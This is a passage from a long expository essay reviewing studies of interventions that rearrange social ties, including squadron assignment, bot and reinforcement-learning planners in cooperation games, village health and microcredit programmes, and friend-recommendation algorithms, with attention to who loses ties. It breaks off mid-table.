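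*Short-term and long-term effects of a social network intervention on friendships* found 41 friendships within the groups when term began, about 15% of all friendships in the year. Some would have formed anyway, since group members were on the same degree programme. To allow for that, the researchers drew up 1,000 other groupings that the same procedure could have produced, which contained 24.5 friendships on average. The introduction day therefore added about 16 friendships, or roughly 6% of the total. The increase was proportionally larger for friendships between men and women, with 20 in the actual groups and an average of 9.3 in the other groupings.

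The extra friendships were still detectable three months after the introduction day but not at five. Group members continued to have more friends in common for seven months, and more friendships between men and women for nine. Only 19 friendships within the groups remained by the end of the first year, partly because some students had left or did not answer the survey. Meanwhile, the students had made many new friends, mostly through the usual routes of degree programme, gender and mutual friends. The researchers suggest that the first friendships may have helped later ones form, but their data could not show this.

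Other experiments make the seed idea more plausible. Kasy, Linos and Mobasseri (2026), in *Causal Inference for Social Network Formation*, studied a professional services firm that randomly assigns new staff to their first project and then lets them find their own. Having a contact in common from that first project made a new hire and a senior colleague about 40% more likely to work together later. At a Danish university, Einsiedler, Harmon and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Social Networks*, randomly assigned new students to social groups of about seven, which met throughout the first semester, and separately to classrooms of about 30. Phone records showed who called, texted and met whom. Sharing a social group raised the chance of a tie by 32 percentage points from a base of 9%, while sharing a classroom raised it by 3 points from a base of 8%. The social groups worked mainly by bringing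 three students together at once, and their effects shrank over time but did not disappear.

The Danish groups probably lasted better because they met for months rather than a day. Their smaller size may also point to one reason the Air Force design was vulnerable. A squadron, like the Danish classroom, has about 30 students, which is too many for anyone to be close friends with all of them, so students have to choose among their squadron-mates. It is much harder to avoid people in a group of seven.

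### What the organiser controls

In all these cases the organiser decided which students would be in a room together, but not which of them became friends. This is close to Adam Smith's complaint about the "man of system", a planner who treats people as chess pieces and forgets that they move by themselves. The Swiss trial could meet its goal with a few new friendships of almost any kind, while the Air Force design needed friendships between the students least inclined to make them. Neither study tracked which ties its participants lost elsewhere, which matters because some village programmes have caused people to lose ties they already had.

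The second difficulty is that students in a new arrangement may not behave as they did in the old one. In a working-paper version of the study, Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2011) compared their experience with a story the economist Milton Friedman told about his work as a wartime statistician. Friedman, who knew no metallurgy, used a regression on existing alloys to propose a new one for high temperatures, and it turned out far worse than the alloys in his data. Carrell and his coauthors also cited Robert Lucas's argument that a statistical relationship can break down once a government tries to exploit it. An early title for the paper was "Beware of Economists Bearing Reduced Forms?" A reduced form is an estimate of an overall effect that leaves out how the effect comes about.

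The same caution applies to LinkedIn. Its finding about ten mutual contacts came from members who saw a mixture of suggestions. If the company filled everyone's list with people who shared about ten contacts with them, members might accept fewer suggestions or let more of the new ties lapse, which could change the shape of the curve.

One answer is to test the arrangement before adopting it. In *Ability Peer Effects in University*, Booij, Leuven and Oosterbeek (2015) varied the mix of ability in economics tutorial groups across a wide range. They estimated that weak and middling students would gain about 0.2 standard deviations in achievement if the university sorted everyone into three ability levels. Weak students in the sorted groups also reported better interactions with their classmates. Sorting by ability is nearly the opposite of the Air Force plan, and the economists could recommend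 it with more confidence because they had observed such groups.

Another answer is to model the friendships as well as the grades. Griffith (2018), in *Random Assignment with Non-Random Peers*, did this with data from Indian schools that offered an after-school programme to some of their girls. In the model, each girl has limited time to divide among her classmates, so a new friendship takes time from the others. Griffith used the model to predict results under an arrangement he had left out of the estimation, and it did well for at least one outcome. *Balancing Efficiency and Equity in Classroom Assignment under Endogenous Peer Effects* (2024) uses software to search for the best classes while predicting which friendships each arrangement would produce. However, predictions for kinds of classes that nobody has tried are still guesses.

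Organisers can also give people a reason to work together. Brady, Insler and Rahman (2014), in *Are You Really the Company You Keep?*, examined over 20,000 first-year students at the US Naval Academy, which also assigns living groups at random. Abler company-mates slightly lowered a student's grades in maths and science, but abler company-mates taking the same course, in groups of ten or fewer, raised them. The researchers argue that students weigh the help they get from abler peers against the discomfort of being unlike them, and that shared coursework makes them more likely to mix. The Air Force design put weak and strong students in the same corridor but gave them no new work to do together.

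The Swiss researchers had approval from an ethics commission and informed consent from every participant. Carrell and colleagues do not mention asking the Air Force students, who could not choose their squadrons in ordinary years either. But ordinary random assignment gives every student the same chance of good peers. This design singled out the weakest third and changed their peers based on a forecast, and those students had the most to lose if it was wrong. Asking them beforehand might also have been useful, because they could have told the economists whom they expected to study with, which the economists had simply assumed in their forecast.

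## Experiments in which software chose the ties

Researchers running an online game have more control over ties than the economists at the Air Force Academy, who could put students in the same corridor but not make them friends. The game's software decides who may connect with whom and records every choice. Shirado and Christakis (2020) used such a game in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* to test whether bots, simple programs that play alongside people, could make a group more cooperative by offering changes to its ties.

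### A game in which cooperation usually collapses

Shirado and Christakis recruited 1,024 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and divided them into groups of 16. Software linked about 30% of the pairs in each group at random, so players began with four or five human neighbours on average. They played 30 rounds over about 24 minutes without knowing when the game would end.

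In each round of what economists call a public-goods game, a player could cooperate, paying $0.05 per neighbour so that each neighbour received $0.10, or defect and pay nothing. The choice applied to all neighbours. A player with five cooperating neighbours earned $0.50 by defecting but only $0.25 by cooperating. Yet if everyone defected, nobody earned anything. Cooperators lose money whenever fewer than half of their neighbours cooperate, which helps explain why cooperation tends to decline over the rounds.

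After each round, players learned what their neighbours had done. The software then picked 5% of the pairs, about six, and let one person in each pair cut the tie if the two had one, or form a tie if they didn't. The other person had no vote.

### Three ways of offering ties

In most groups the researchers added 16 bots, one attached to each player, and most of these bots cooperated in every round. In three conditions the bots also gave their players extra chances to change ties, which the players could refuse. Some bots offered to make or cut ties at random, some offered only to make ties with people who had just cooperated, and some offered only to cut ties with people who had just defected. Eight groups played under each condition.

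| What the bots offered | Players cooperating in round 1 | Players cooperating in round 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random changes | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| New ties to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting ties with defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The rise of 19 points in the last row slightly overstates the method's effect. Players made their first choice before any bot had offered them anything, so the differences between starting rates are due to chance. Measured from the average starting rate across the main conditions, 68.2%, the gain is 11 points. The gap of 43 points between these groups and the groups without bots is still very large. Bots that cooperated but made no offers did not stop the decline, and neither did bots that copied their player's previous choice, so the effect came from the bots' offers rather than their good example.

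Cutting ties helped because a cooperator earns more with fewer defecting neighbours. A cooperator with five neighbours, three of whom cooperate, earns $0.05 a round. Dropping one of the two defectors raises that to $0.10, and dropping both raises it to $0.15. In the researchers' analysis of individual decisions, players were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did, and less likely when they had more neighbours overall. Dropping a defector reduces the total number of neighbours without reducing the number who cooperate.

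A defector who gains a cooperating neighbour earns another $0.10 a round and has little new reason to change. The cooperator gains a neighbour who takes and gives nothing back. Groups whose bots cut ties became sparser at first, but their players soon formed new ties, and by the last round they had about as many as groups without bots. Cooperators had clustered together and had gradually come to earn more than defectors.

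The offers of new ties may have done much of their damage because only one of the two players had to accept. Zhu (2026), in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, reanalysed a similar game with 1,462 players in which both people had to agree to a new tie. Cooperators accepted only about one in five offers of a tie to a defector, while defectors accepted more than four in five offers of a tie to a cooperator.

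### One bot, and bots that players knew about

In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis gave each of eight groups one bot with five ties. If a neighbour had defected, the bot cut that tie and formed one with a cooperator. If a neighbour had cooperated but was tied to a defector, the bot offered to cut the tie between them. If a neighbour had cooperated and so had everyone tied to them, the bot offered to introduce the neighbour to another cooperator.

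Cooperation improved significantly compared with the groups that had no bot. More than half of the bot's interventions in the later rounds were introductions, which had severely reduced cooperation when bots made them from the start. The bot also moved to the edge of the network. Introductions seem safe once few defectors are left to exploit them. The researchers did not test a lone bot that only cooperated, although 16 such bots had made no difference in the first experiment.

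In nearly all of these groups, players did not know that bots were present, though they had consented to take part in a study that a Yale ethics committee had approved. In one extra condition, the researchers told players which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots. The bots that cut ties with defectors worked there too, so secrecy was unnecessary in this game. However, a player who knows that an offer comes from a bot may still not know what the bots are designed to achieve.

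### The players who lost their ties

Shirado and Christakis describe cutting ties as a form of "decentralized ostracism". A player with no neighbours left had no choice to make in that round and could earn nothing. The researchers report the average level of cooperation, the number of ties, and the earnings of cooperators and defectors, but not how many players ended up alone or for how long.

The bots also classified people by a single choice. Some players cooperate as long as others do, and defect only because their neighbours have been exploiting them. Zhu calls their isolation a "problem of segregation". In Zhu's data, defectors who took about 2.7 times as long to decide had 44% higher odds of cooperating in the next round, so a bot that cuts off every defector also cuts off people who were about to change their minds. Zhu suggests using decision times to find defectors worth connecting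 to cooperators. Nobody has tested this, and it would require software to infer people's intentions from how fast they clicked.

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind found a gentler method in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, which used the same payoffs and groups of 16, but only 15 rounds. A program called a social planner saw the whole network and recommended changes that players could accept or reject. Across the conditions, 69.5% of players cooperated at the start. By the end, the rate had fallen to 42.8% in groups whose ties never changed and 57.0% in groups that received random recommendations. It fell to 61.2% with a planner modelled on the earlier bots, which separated defectors from cooperators and then linked cooperators. This planner slowed the decline but did not raise cooperation. The result weakens the case for cutting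 people off, though the experiment was not an exact repetition, since the planner was not a player and paid nothing into the game.

The fourth planner was a neural network that learned by trial and error over millions of rounds with simulated players, which imitated how real people had behaved in the other conditions. Under this planner, the cooperation rate was 77.7% by the end of the game. The planner recommended ties between cooperators almost whenever it could. Early in the game it also offered defectors ties to cooperators, but later it recommended cutting more of the ties between the two groups. Cooperators formed a well-connected core, and defectors were mostly at the edge, with few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

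The planner arrived at that target shape through training, without the DeepMind team specifying it. The team rewarded the planner for a combination of the players' money and the quality of its recommendations. The researchers then wrote the pattern down as a simple rule based on the round number and the players' last choices. When a cooperator and a defector had a tie, for example, the rule recommended cutting it with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, the rule worked as well as the neural network, which helps anyone who has to explain such a system to the people in it.

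The gentler method also has drawbacks. Defectors never earned less than cooperators on average, so cooperators kept subsidising them, although the final sums were more equal than under the other planners. The planner also recommended cutting practically every tie between two defectors, which left defectors dependent on cooperators for connections.

Anyone who cites these games to defend exclusion must therefore explain why the milder rule, which did better, would not be enough, and why results from a 24-minute game would apply to a workplace or a village. In the game, defecting means pressing a button, everyone can see who did it, and exclusion ends when the players are paid. A colleague who contributes little may be ill or badly managed, and software that persuades others to drop that person removes the people most likely to help. Shirado and Christakis say that laboratory results do not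 translate directly into the real world, and they leave open how accurate a bot's information must be. They suggest uses such as reducing online harassment, where the offence is at least on record.

### Why an added tie can do harm

In the game, players could often replace a lost tie within a few rounds. Outside it, an introduction can displace a friendship of many years. Wilder, Ou and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Network Structure for Preventative Health*, built this into an algorithm for programmes that try to prevent obesity by giving people healthy "buddies" or support groups. Each person in their model has a health score between 0 and 1. At every step the person moves some way towards the average of those who influence them:

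new score = (1 − λ) × own score + λ × average score of the people who influence them

Whenever a person gains an influence, they lose an old one, because people can keep up only so many relationships.

As an invented example, suppose that λ is 0.5 and a programme pairs a patient at 0.2 with a buddy at 0.9. The patient has two friends at 0.4 and the buddy has two at 0.8, and each drops one to make room. The patient reaches 0.425 instead of 0.30, a gain of 0.125. But the buddy, who now has a friend at 0.2, falls to 0.70 instead of 0.85, a loss of 0.15. The pair is worse off overall, and the buddy's decline will next affect everyone who takes the buddy as an example. The algorithm would still record the introduction as a success, because it maximises only the health of the people the programme targets.

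If a programme puts too many unhealthy members in one support group, they can reinforce each other's habits, which Wilder and colleagues call "deviancy training". To avoid this, their algorithm fills all the groups at once, adding one member at a time.

Most of the algorithm's advantage in pairing people came from choosing which old ties to end. On a Facebook network of 2,888 people, the targeted people's combined health improved by 264 points when the algorithm also picked the friendships to drop, and by 81 when people dropped friends at random. A health worker who followed the better plan would have to tell patients whom to see less often, and the programme would have no reason to consult the friends being dropped. Wilder and colleagues tested the algorithm only in simulations, which assume that people's weight follows their friends' average.

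### A two-month test of chosen chat partners

Hung, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Algorithms towards Network Intervention*, tested their algorithm on people. They aimed for low clustering, where a person's friends mostly do not know each other, because earlier studies had associated high clustering with depression and low self-esteem. A recommender that ranks people by mutual friends pushes toward high clustering.

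In the ten-person office, introducing Ana to Jon from the other floor would cut her clustering from 1 to 0.33. Introducing her to Dan would leave it at 1, because Dan already knows both of her friends, but would raise Cara's from 0.50 to 0.67. The algorithm rejects suggestions like the introduction to Dan because it limits how far any person's clustering may rise. It is one of the few systems in this field with built-in protection for third parties, though only on this measure. It also never removes a tie, on the grounds that removing one would undermine support people already have.

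The study followed 424 students and employees aged 18 to 25, who had 638 friendships among them at the start. Hung and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups of 103 and do not account for the other 12. They told three groups to chat online with particular people, chosen by the new algorithm or by one of two older methods. The control group had no assigned chats. Every week for eight weeks, participants filled in questionnaires on anxiety, stress, emotions and well-being.

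The group with the new algorithm improved on all four measures compared with the control group. Its anxiety score, estimated by the model at about 13 at the start, fell by 0.61 points a week more than the control group's, or about four points over the study. Its stress score started at about 15 and fell by an extra 0.19 points a week. Neither older method significantly improved any measure. About 80% of participants said they had enjoyed chatting with the suggested person, and 84% said they would be willing to become friends.

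The best feature of the design is the comparison with older methods, because people in those groups also had someone new to talk to. On average, people improved more with the new algorithm than with the older methods on all four measures. However, Hung and colleagues tested each group for statistical significance only against the control group. A rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that chance could explain the new algorithm's lead over the older methods on anxiety and well-being, but its lead on emotions seems unlikely to be due to chance. Participants also rated their own moods and knew whether the researchers had given them a chat partner.

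The researchers set each algorithm to add 28 ties, which can involve at most 56 people. If that was the total for a group, nearly half of its members got no new partner, and it is hard to see how they could have shared in the benefit. The study ended after two months and did not establish whether any of the chats became friendships. There is some reason to doubt that the ties would last, because the Danish social groups that Einsiedler and colleagues studied worked mainly by closing triangles, whereas this algorithm looks for partners with few friends in common.

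### Later trials

A larger trial with a less directive tool found no benefit. Band, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing a facilitated social network intervention for health outcomes*, recruited 469 adults at risk of loneliness or isolation through 44 community organisations in England. With a trained helper, people in the intervention group used a web tool to map those who mattered to them, then answered questions about their interests. The tool showed them matching groups and activities nearby. After six months, their mental health score was 0.21 points better than that of people who received the usual support. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.74 to 2.16, which rules out the four-point gain that the trial was designed to detect. Loneliness and isolation did not improve meaningfully either.

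The pandemic partly explains this, since about a third of participants had their follow-up during the first lockdown, when there was little to join. But the tool also left lonely people to take the hardest step themselves, walking into a room of strangers. Of all the programmes here, this one gave people the most say over their own ties, and it changed the least. Hung and colleagues told people whom to talk to, and most participants said they liked it. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether being told made the difference, but a trial could compare the two approaches directly.

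Evidence on introductions between patients is more limited. *Some other poor soul's problems* (2022) describes a 12-week trial on CaringBridge, a site where people write about an illness. The trial sent 79 users weekly emails suggesting others to read and contact. It found that people wanted such suggestions, but it tested feasibility, not whether users' health improved.

In the newest work, an organiser chooses an aim and software searches for the arrangement that serves it. Chen and You (2026), in *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments*, apply this to seating plans in Hungarian schools. A class of 30 has about six quadrillion possible pairings of deskmates, so a school can try only a tiny fraction. Their method estimates how much sitting together raises each pair's chance of friendship, then looks for the best plan. When the aim was as many friendships as possible, the predicted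 number rose, but compared with random seating, weaker students had fewer friends among the stronger students. When the aim was to give weaker students more access to stronger friends, both the number of friendships and that access rose.

These results are forecasts from a fitted model, as the Air Force economists' were, and no class has yet been seated according to them. A head teacher can still use them to see the probable trade-offs of each aim before changing the seating. In a second application, to meeting groups for business owners, giving extra weight to small firms instead of treating all firms equally changed both the groups and how the predicted revenue gain was split between small and large firms.

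## Village ties lost after health and microcredit programmes

Unlike the experiments described so far, most aid programmes don't try to rearrange people's ties. They might teach parents to care for a newborn, for example, or offer small loans. But researchers who mapped villages in Honduras and India before and after such programmes found that people's ties had changed, including those of people who took no part.

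### Health visits in Honduras

Between late 2016 and August 2018, health workers in the Copán region of western Honduras visited selected households once a month. They spent an hour or more teaching each family about pregnancy, newborn care and childhood illness, including how to treat diarrhoea with zinc, which few people there knew about. *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks* (Papamichalis, Forastiere and colleagues, 2025) examined how the visits affected the ties of 8,331 people in 110 villages.

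The researchers used two lotteries. The first determined whether 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 75% or 100% of households in each village would receive visits. The second picked the households. This let the team compare unvisited people whose neighbours received visits with people in villages that received none. Before and after the programme, surveyors asked villagers whom they went to for health advice, whom they could borrow 200 lempiras from, and whom they spent free time with or confided in. At the start, people had 13 ties on average, of which 7.4 were friendships, 2.9 were for health advice and 2.7 were financial.

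The effect on health advice depended on how many households had visits. The changes below are relative to villages without visits.

| Change in health-advice ties | 5–30% of households visited | 50–100% of households visited |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the village | −6.4% (p = 0.04) | +7.2% (p = 0.009) |
| People in visited households | −12.9% (p = 0.007) | +8.0% (p = 0.006) |
| People in unvisited households | −5.1% (not significant) | +3.8% (not significant) |

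In villages without visits, 64% of health-advice ties lasted the two years. Applying the study's odds ratios to that figure gives rough estimates for villages where few households were visited. About 57% of ties lasted when a visited person had relied on an unvisited one for advice, about 53% when an unvisited person had relied on a visited one, and about 72% when both had been visited.

Papamichalis and colleagues suggest that visited people became more self-reliant or choosier about whose advice they trusted. The losses among unvisited people are harder to explain, because they stopped consulting neighbours who had just had nearly two years of lessons. The researchers suggest that the lessons spread second-hand and made unvisited people more self-reliant too, but the surveys didn't record why people stopped naming someone. Where most households had visits, visited people could easily find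 others who knew the same things, and the researchers think a critical mass forms at around 30%. The evidence for gains is weaker than for losses, because the 7.2% increase falls to 3.7% and is no longer statistically significant when ties within households are excluded.

In villages where few households had visits, unvisited people who had named or been named by a visited person lost health-advice ties equal to 54% of the average villager's. This likely overstates the effect. People with many contacts are much more likely to know a visited person, so this group probably started with unusually many ties and had more to lose. Unvisited people with no visited contact gained 9%, which the researchers attribute largely to selection. The average across the two groups, which had 661 and 2,280 people respectively, is the 5.1% loss in the table. That is the fairer estimate because it compares groups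 that the lottery created.

Ties unrelated to health also changed. Where few households had visits, the number of ties of all three kinds combined fell by 5.1%, and financial ties fell by 6.7%. The effect on friendship is unclear, because the main text reports no significant overall change but a supplementary table lists a 10.8% fall. In all three networks, ties between two visited people were more likely to form and to last.

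The distribution of ties per person changed no more in villages with visits than in those without. Averaged over every village, the programme changed the number of health-advice ties by only 0.06%, because losses in some villages cancelled out gains in others. But where most households had visits, clustering in the health-advice network rose by about a third, so the arrangement of ties changed more than their average number did.

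### When a lender arrives

In 2006 the microfinance lender BSS planned to start making small loans in 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. It had reached 43 of them by the end of 2010, when a crisis in the industry stopped its expansion. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues mapped the ties between households before the lender came and again in 2012 (*Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit Markets*, 2024).

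In villages the lender never reached, households initially had ties to about 11.4% of the other households on average. The lender's arrival was associated with a drop of 1.3 percentage points, or 11% of that baseline (p = 0.08). The lender, BSS, chose the 43 villages it entered, so other differences between the villages could have contributed to the drop.

A second study in the city of Hyderabad avoided that problem. Another lender, Spandana, chose by lottery which 52 of 104 neighbourhoods it would enter first. The rest got access two years later, and in 2010 the same crisis ended its lending everywhere. When the researchers surveyed the city in 2012, two years after the loans had stopped, the neighbourhoods with longer access still had about a fifth fewer ties (p = 0.06). Because both groups had access, this measures the effect of more microcredit against less.

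Only 18.5% of households in the Karnataka villages with the lender took a loan. If only ties involving a borrower had disappeared, nearly half of them would have had to go to account for the loss, which the economists considered implausible. They therefore looked at people unlikely to borrow. They trained software on the villages with loans to recognise likely borrowers, then used it to sort households in all the villages into likely and unlikely borrowers.

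From 2006 to 2012, 48% of the ties between two unlikely borrowers survived in villages without the lender, and the survival rate was 5.8 percentage points lower in villages with it (p = 0.002). The rate was also 4.9 points lower for ties between a likely and an unlikely borrower, and 1.9 points lower for ties between two likely borrowers, though this last difference could be due to chance. New ties between unlikely borrowers also became less common, falling 2.3 points from a base of 7.5%. Their advice ties broke about as often as their financial ones, although the lender dealt only in money. In Hyderabad, the chance of a tie between two unlikely borrowers fell by 0.5 to 0.7 points from a base of 2.7%, depending on the statistical controls.

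Unlikely borrowers seem to have lost ties at least as often as likely borrowers, but it is less certain that they lost more. In Karnataka, the gap between the two groups is not significant once the analysis includes controls, and in Hyderabad there was no clear gap. The software also sorted households unevenly, labelling 54% of those in Karnataka villages without the lender as likely borrowers, but only about a third in villages with it. A simpler method that labelled the two sets of villages evenly gave similar results in Karnataka and noisier ones in Hyderabad.

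The lost ties came with worse access to money. Unlikely borrowers in Karnataka borrowed 562 rupees less from friends (p = 0.09) and 845 rupees less from self-help groups, in which women pool money and lend to one another (p = 0.03). In Hyderabad, when an unlikely borrower's income fell by 100 rupees, the household cut its non-food spending by about 6 rupees in neighbourhoods with shorter access to microcredit and by about 13 in those with longer access. Likely borrowers coped as well as before, so the harm fell on households that the lender had no reason to consult. Banerjee and colleagues do not claim that lost ties caused all of this, since borrowers might also have stopped contributing to a common fund for the poor.

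### Why people who never borrowed lost friends

In most economic models, a tie depends on what the two people get out of it. By that logic, two households with no interest in microcredit should have stayed friends, and might even have grown closer as their borrowing neighbours lost interest in them. The economists explain the lost ties by proposing that people cannot fully choose whom they meet. They go to the town square or a tea shop, which takes time, and see whoever else has turned up. Friends who stop running into each other drift apart, and strangers who meet become friends only if both want to.

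In the model, each person chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and the chance that two people meet is the product of their efforts. Over time, a person's number of ties with any group settles at:

ties = people in the group × chance that both sides want the tie × own effort × the group's effort

The effort that suits a person best depends in turn on everybody else's:

effort = (pleasure of going out + expected value of ties, given how much others go out) / cost of going out

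A loan may reduce borrowers' need to swap small sums with their neighbours, so they go out a little less. Unlikely borrowers who depended on them for money then have less reason to go out, and may cut back even more. In an invented example, everyone's effort to socialise starts at 0.8, and the chance that two people meet is the product of their efforts, 0.64. If likely borrowers drop to 0.75 and unlikely ones to 0.70, the chance of meeting falls by 12% for two likely borrowers and by 23%, to 0.49, for two unlikely borrowers, even though the unlikely borrowers like each other as much as before.

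In Karnataka, groups of three friends with no likely borrower were 7.8 percentage points more likely to lose at least one tie in villages with the lender than in villages without it, the largest effect for any mix of three. These groups should have been safe if ties between unlikely borrowers broke because a mutual friend had borrowed. The economists also developed the model before they analysed the Hyderabad networks, so the second study was a real test of whether the pattern would recur. But the studies did not track how often people went to the tea shop, and the economists accept that other mechanisms could produce the same losses.

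### Programmes that added ties

An outside programme can also bring people together. Banerjee and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Nepal by Margherita Comola and Silvia Prina, in which people who received savings accounts kept more of their existing ties and formed more new ones with people who had no account.

Derksen and Souza (2025), in *Who Knows?*, gave only a randomly chosen fifth of students at four Malawian boarding schools access to Wikipedia for a school year. The students had no phones and no other internet access. Eight months later, a pair with one chosen and one unchosen student was 0.7 points more likely to share information than a pair of unchosen students, and chosen students had almost one more information tie each than the others. Personal friendships did not detectably change. The researchers then gave every student a question about recent news. Of the unchosen students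 who found the answer, 72% had asked a friend with access.

This is the opposite of what happened in Honduras, where unvisited people consulted visited ones less. One possible reason is that students can look up something new on Wikipedia every day, whereas a neighbour can pass on a lesson about zinc only once. Boarding students also can't avoid each other, which makes the drift in the tea-shop model less likely. Still, the Malawian study had no schools without the programme, so Derksen and Souza could not directly observe whether ties among the unchosen students had suffered, and they used a model to estimate what would have happened without it.

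### What a trial would have to record

Health trials usually measure health. *Induction of social contagion* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports the main results of the Honduran trial across 117 measures of knowledge, attitudes and practice. The trial found that lessons spread from visited households to others, and that choosing households through friends' nominations let the programme reach a given level of uptake with fewer visits. This helps villagers, since parents who know how to treat diarrhoea are better off whoever taught them. But these measures cannot show whether fewer people now consult a woman whose advice they used to seek.

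A trial that measures ties can still miss the loss if it compares participants only with their neighbours. Where few Honduran households had visits, visited people lost 12.9% of their health-advice ties relative to people in villages without visits. Compared with unvisited people in their own villages, who were also losing ties, they were only about 7% worse off, a difference that could be due to chance. In Hyderabad, comparing neighbours would falsely suggest success. Longer access to microcredit put likely borrowers 0.57 financial ties ahead of unlikely ones, but 0.36 of that gap was ties that the unlikely borrowers had lost. Trials therefore need comparison communities that get the programme later or not at all.

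Surveyors must also ask people outside the programme about one another. If they interview only the 20% of households in a programme, they will hear about roughly 36% of a village's ties, because either side can report a tie. They will miss the ties between two households outside it, which are the ones that vanished in Karnataka. The economists there interviewed 46% of households at the start and so captured about 71% of the ties, including many between households that later had no loan.

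A single question about friends is also not enough to measure lost ties. The Karnataka survey covered 12 kinds of contact, including lending rice, giving advice and praying together, and the advice ties showed that the damage had spread beyond money. Hostile ties matter too, and *Deep description of static and dynamic network ties in Honduran villages* (2026) examines conflict alongside friendship, health advice and money among 20,232 people in the 176 villages of the wider trial. Papamichalis and colleagues analysed only the three friendly kinds of tie, so their results do not show whether former confidants had fallen out or just stopped talking.

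The last requirement is a follow-up long enough to show whether ties recover. The Honduran network study compared networks in 2016 and 2018, when the visits had only just ended, so the ties may since have recovered or weakened further. The Hyderabad survey took place six years after the lender arrived. It was also fairly cheap, because the researchers interviewed about 55 households per neighbourhood and asked questions such as how many households they knew with five or more children. A statistical model can use the answers to estimate the density of the whole network, but not to identify which ties were lost.

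Before the visits began, Shakya, Stafford and colleagues (2017) listed changes to village networks among the aims of the Honduran trial in its published plan, *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change*. They cited the Air Force Academy's divided squadrons as a warning and anticipated that people who took up the new practices might cluster together, leaving the others to form their own clusters.

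### An inference for recommenders

Neither programme used a recommender, so any lesson for software is an inference. Like the health workers and the lenders, a recommender reaches only part of a community, since some people don't use the platform and others ignore its suggestions. If those who follow the suggestions spend more time with new contacts and less in the places where everyone used to meet, people who never saw a suggestion could lose touch with one another. The effect could also be the opposite, as it was in Malawi, if the new contacts give users something others want to ask them about.

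A platform could test whether its suggestions lead people to lose ties by varying the share of people in each town who see them, as the Honduran team varied the share of households that received visits, and by surveying non-users as well as users. LinkedIn's experiments assigned suggestions to individual members and counted the ties that each member initiated, so they could not have detected a lost tie between people who weren't on the site, such as two former colleagues who stopped meeting for lunch.

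## Friend recommendations and the mixing of social groups

A recommender that suggests friends of friends needs no information about anyone's race, sex or income. It can still change how much the groups in a community mix, because people's friends, and their friends' friends, tend to be like them. Some researchers expect these suggestions to isolate groups, while others have shown that they can bring groups together. The effect depends largely on why people's friends resemble them.

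### Why friends are alike

Some homophily follows from group sizes alone, because members of a large majority will mostly befriend one another even if ties form at random. In 2001 the sociologists Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and James Cook named this baseline homophily. They called anything above it inbreeding homophily, which is roughly what Coleman's index measures. Inbreeding homophily does not prove that people prefer others like themselves, because schools, jobs and neighbourhoods sort people before they choose anyone. *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (Kossinets and Watts, 2009) therefore divides homophily differently, into choice homophily, which comes from people's preferences, and induced homophily, which comes from the mix of people they get a chance to meet.

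Kossinets and Watts followed the emails of 30,396 students, staff and others at a large American university for a year. They counted two people as having a tie if each had written to the other in the past 60 days. They also gave each pair a similarity score from 0 to 6, with one point for each match on gender, age, status, field, year and whether the person came from the United States.

Among all pairs of people without a tie, the most similar were roughly 50 times as likely as the least similar to form one on a given day. Among pairs with a mutual contact, the most similar were only about four times as likely. Among pairs who shared a group or activity, which the researchers inferred from bulk emails sent to both people, similarity made almost no difference. Most of the apparent preference for similar people came from whom people had the opportunity to meet. About 60% of new ties connected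 people with a mutual contact, and about 30% connected people with a shared activity, with some ties counted in both groups.

But people's earlier choices had helped decide who was within reach. The most similar pairs were about 14 times as likely as the least similar to acquire a mutual contact. A mild preference, applied at every step, can therefore build up into strong sorting. The data did not include race or income, on which preferences may be stronger. A recommender influences who is within reach, which seems to matter most, but it usually draws its candidates from a network in which people are already sorted.

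### One visible mutual follower

Friends of friends may become friends because they go to the same barbecues or share a hobby, or because having a mutual friend itself makes them more likely to connect. In *Tendencies toward triadic closure* (2025), Mosleh, Eckles and Rand separated these explanations with an experiment on X, formerly Twitter.

MIT Sloan's *The invisible handshake* (2025) describes the method. The researchers had human-looking bot accounts follow ordinary users, some of whom followed back. Suppose Ben follows a bot and Ana follows Ben. The bot then follows Ana, who can see on its profile that Ben follows it. For the comparison group, the researchers first broke the link between Ben and the bot by briefly blocking and unblocking him, or used another bot with no link to Ben. They counted how many people in Ana's position followed the bot back.

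A visible mutual follower raised that number by 35%. If 10 in 100 people would have followed back anyway, 13 or 14 did so with the cue. The effect was larger when the user had interacted more with the mutual follower. It was also much smaller than the gap in ordinary network data. At the university, people with a contact in common were about 30 times as likely to form a tie as people one step further apart. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast suggests that most triadic closure comes from shared lives and that a smaller part comes from the mutual friend alone. (Because the bots looked human, the users had no way of knowing that they were in an experiment.)

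A recommender shows users friends of friends, which creates a chance to meet, and often displays the number of mutual friends, the cue that Mosleh and colleagues tested. Users' own behaviour can have a similar effect. In *Emergent structures of attention on social media*, Smith, Green and colleagues (2025) found that amplification on Twitter causes triangles to close, and they call the person in the middle an "attention broker".

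### Five algorithms and one minority

In *Link recommendations* (2022), Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues compared five recommenders on artificial networks of 1,000 people, 30% of them in a minority group. In each of 30 rounds, everyone followed the recommender's top suggestion and dropped one existing follow at random. The researchers repeated this on networks that differed in how strongly each group initially tended to follow its own members.

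The researchers tracked clustering, the inequality of follower numbers, and the minority's visibility, meaning its share of the most prominent tenth of accounts. They measured prominence with PageRank, which gives more credit for followers who are prominent. All five algorithms raised clustering, but their effects on the other two measures differed.

| Algorithm | Whom it suggests | Inequality of followers | Minority's visibility |
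|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised PageRank, Who to Follow (Twitter's method) and two-hops | Accounts that the user can reach through the people they follow | Rises | Mostly unchanged, but falls when both groups mainly follow each other |
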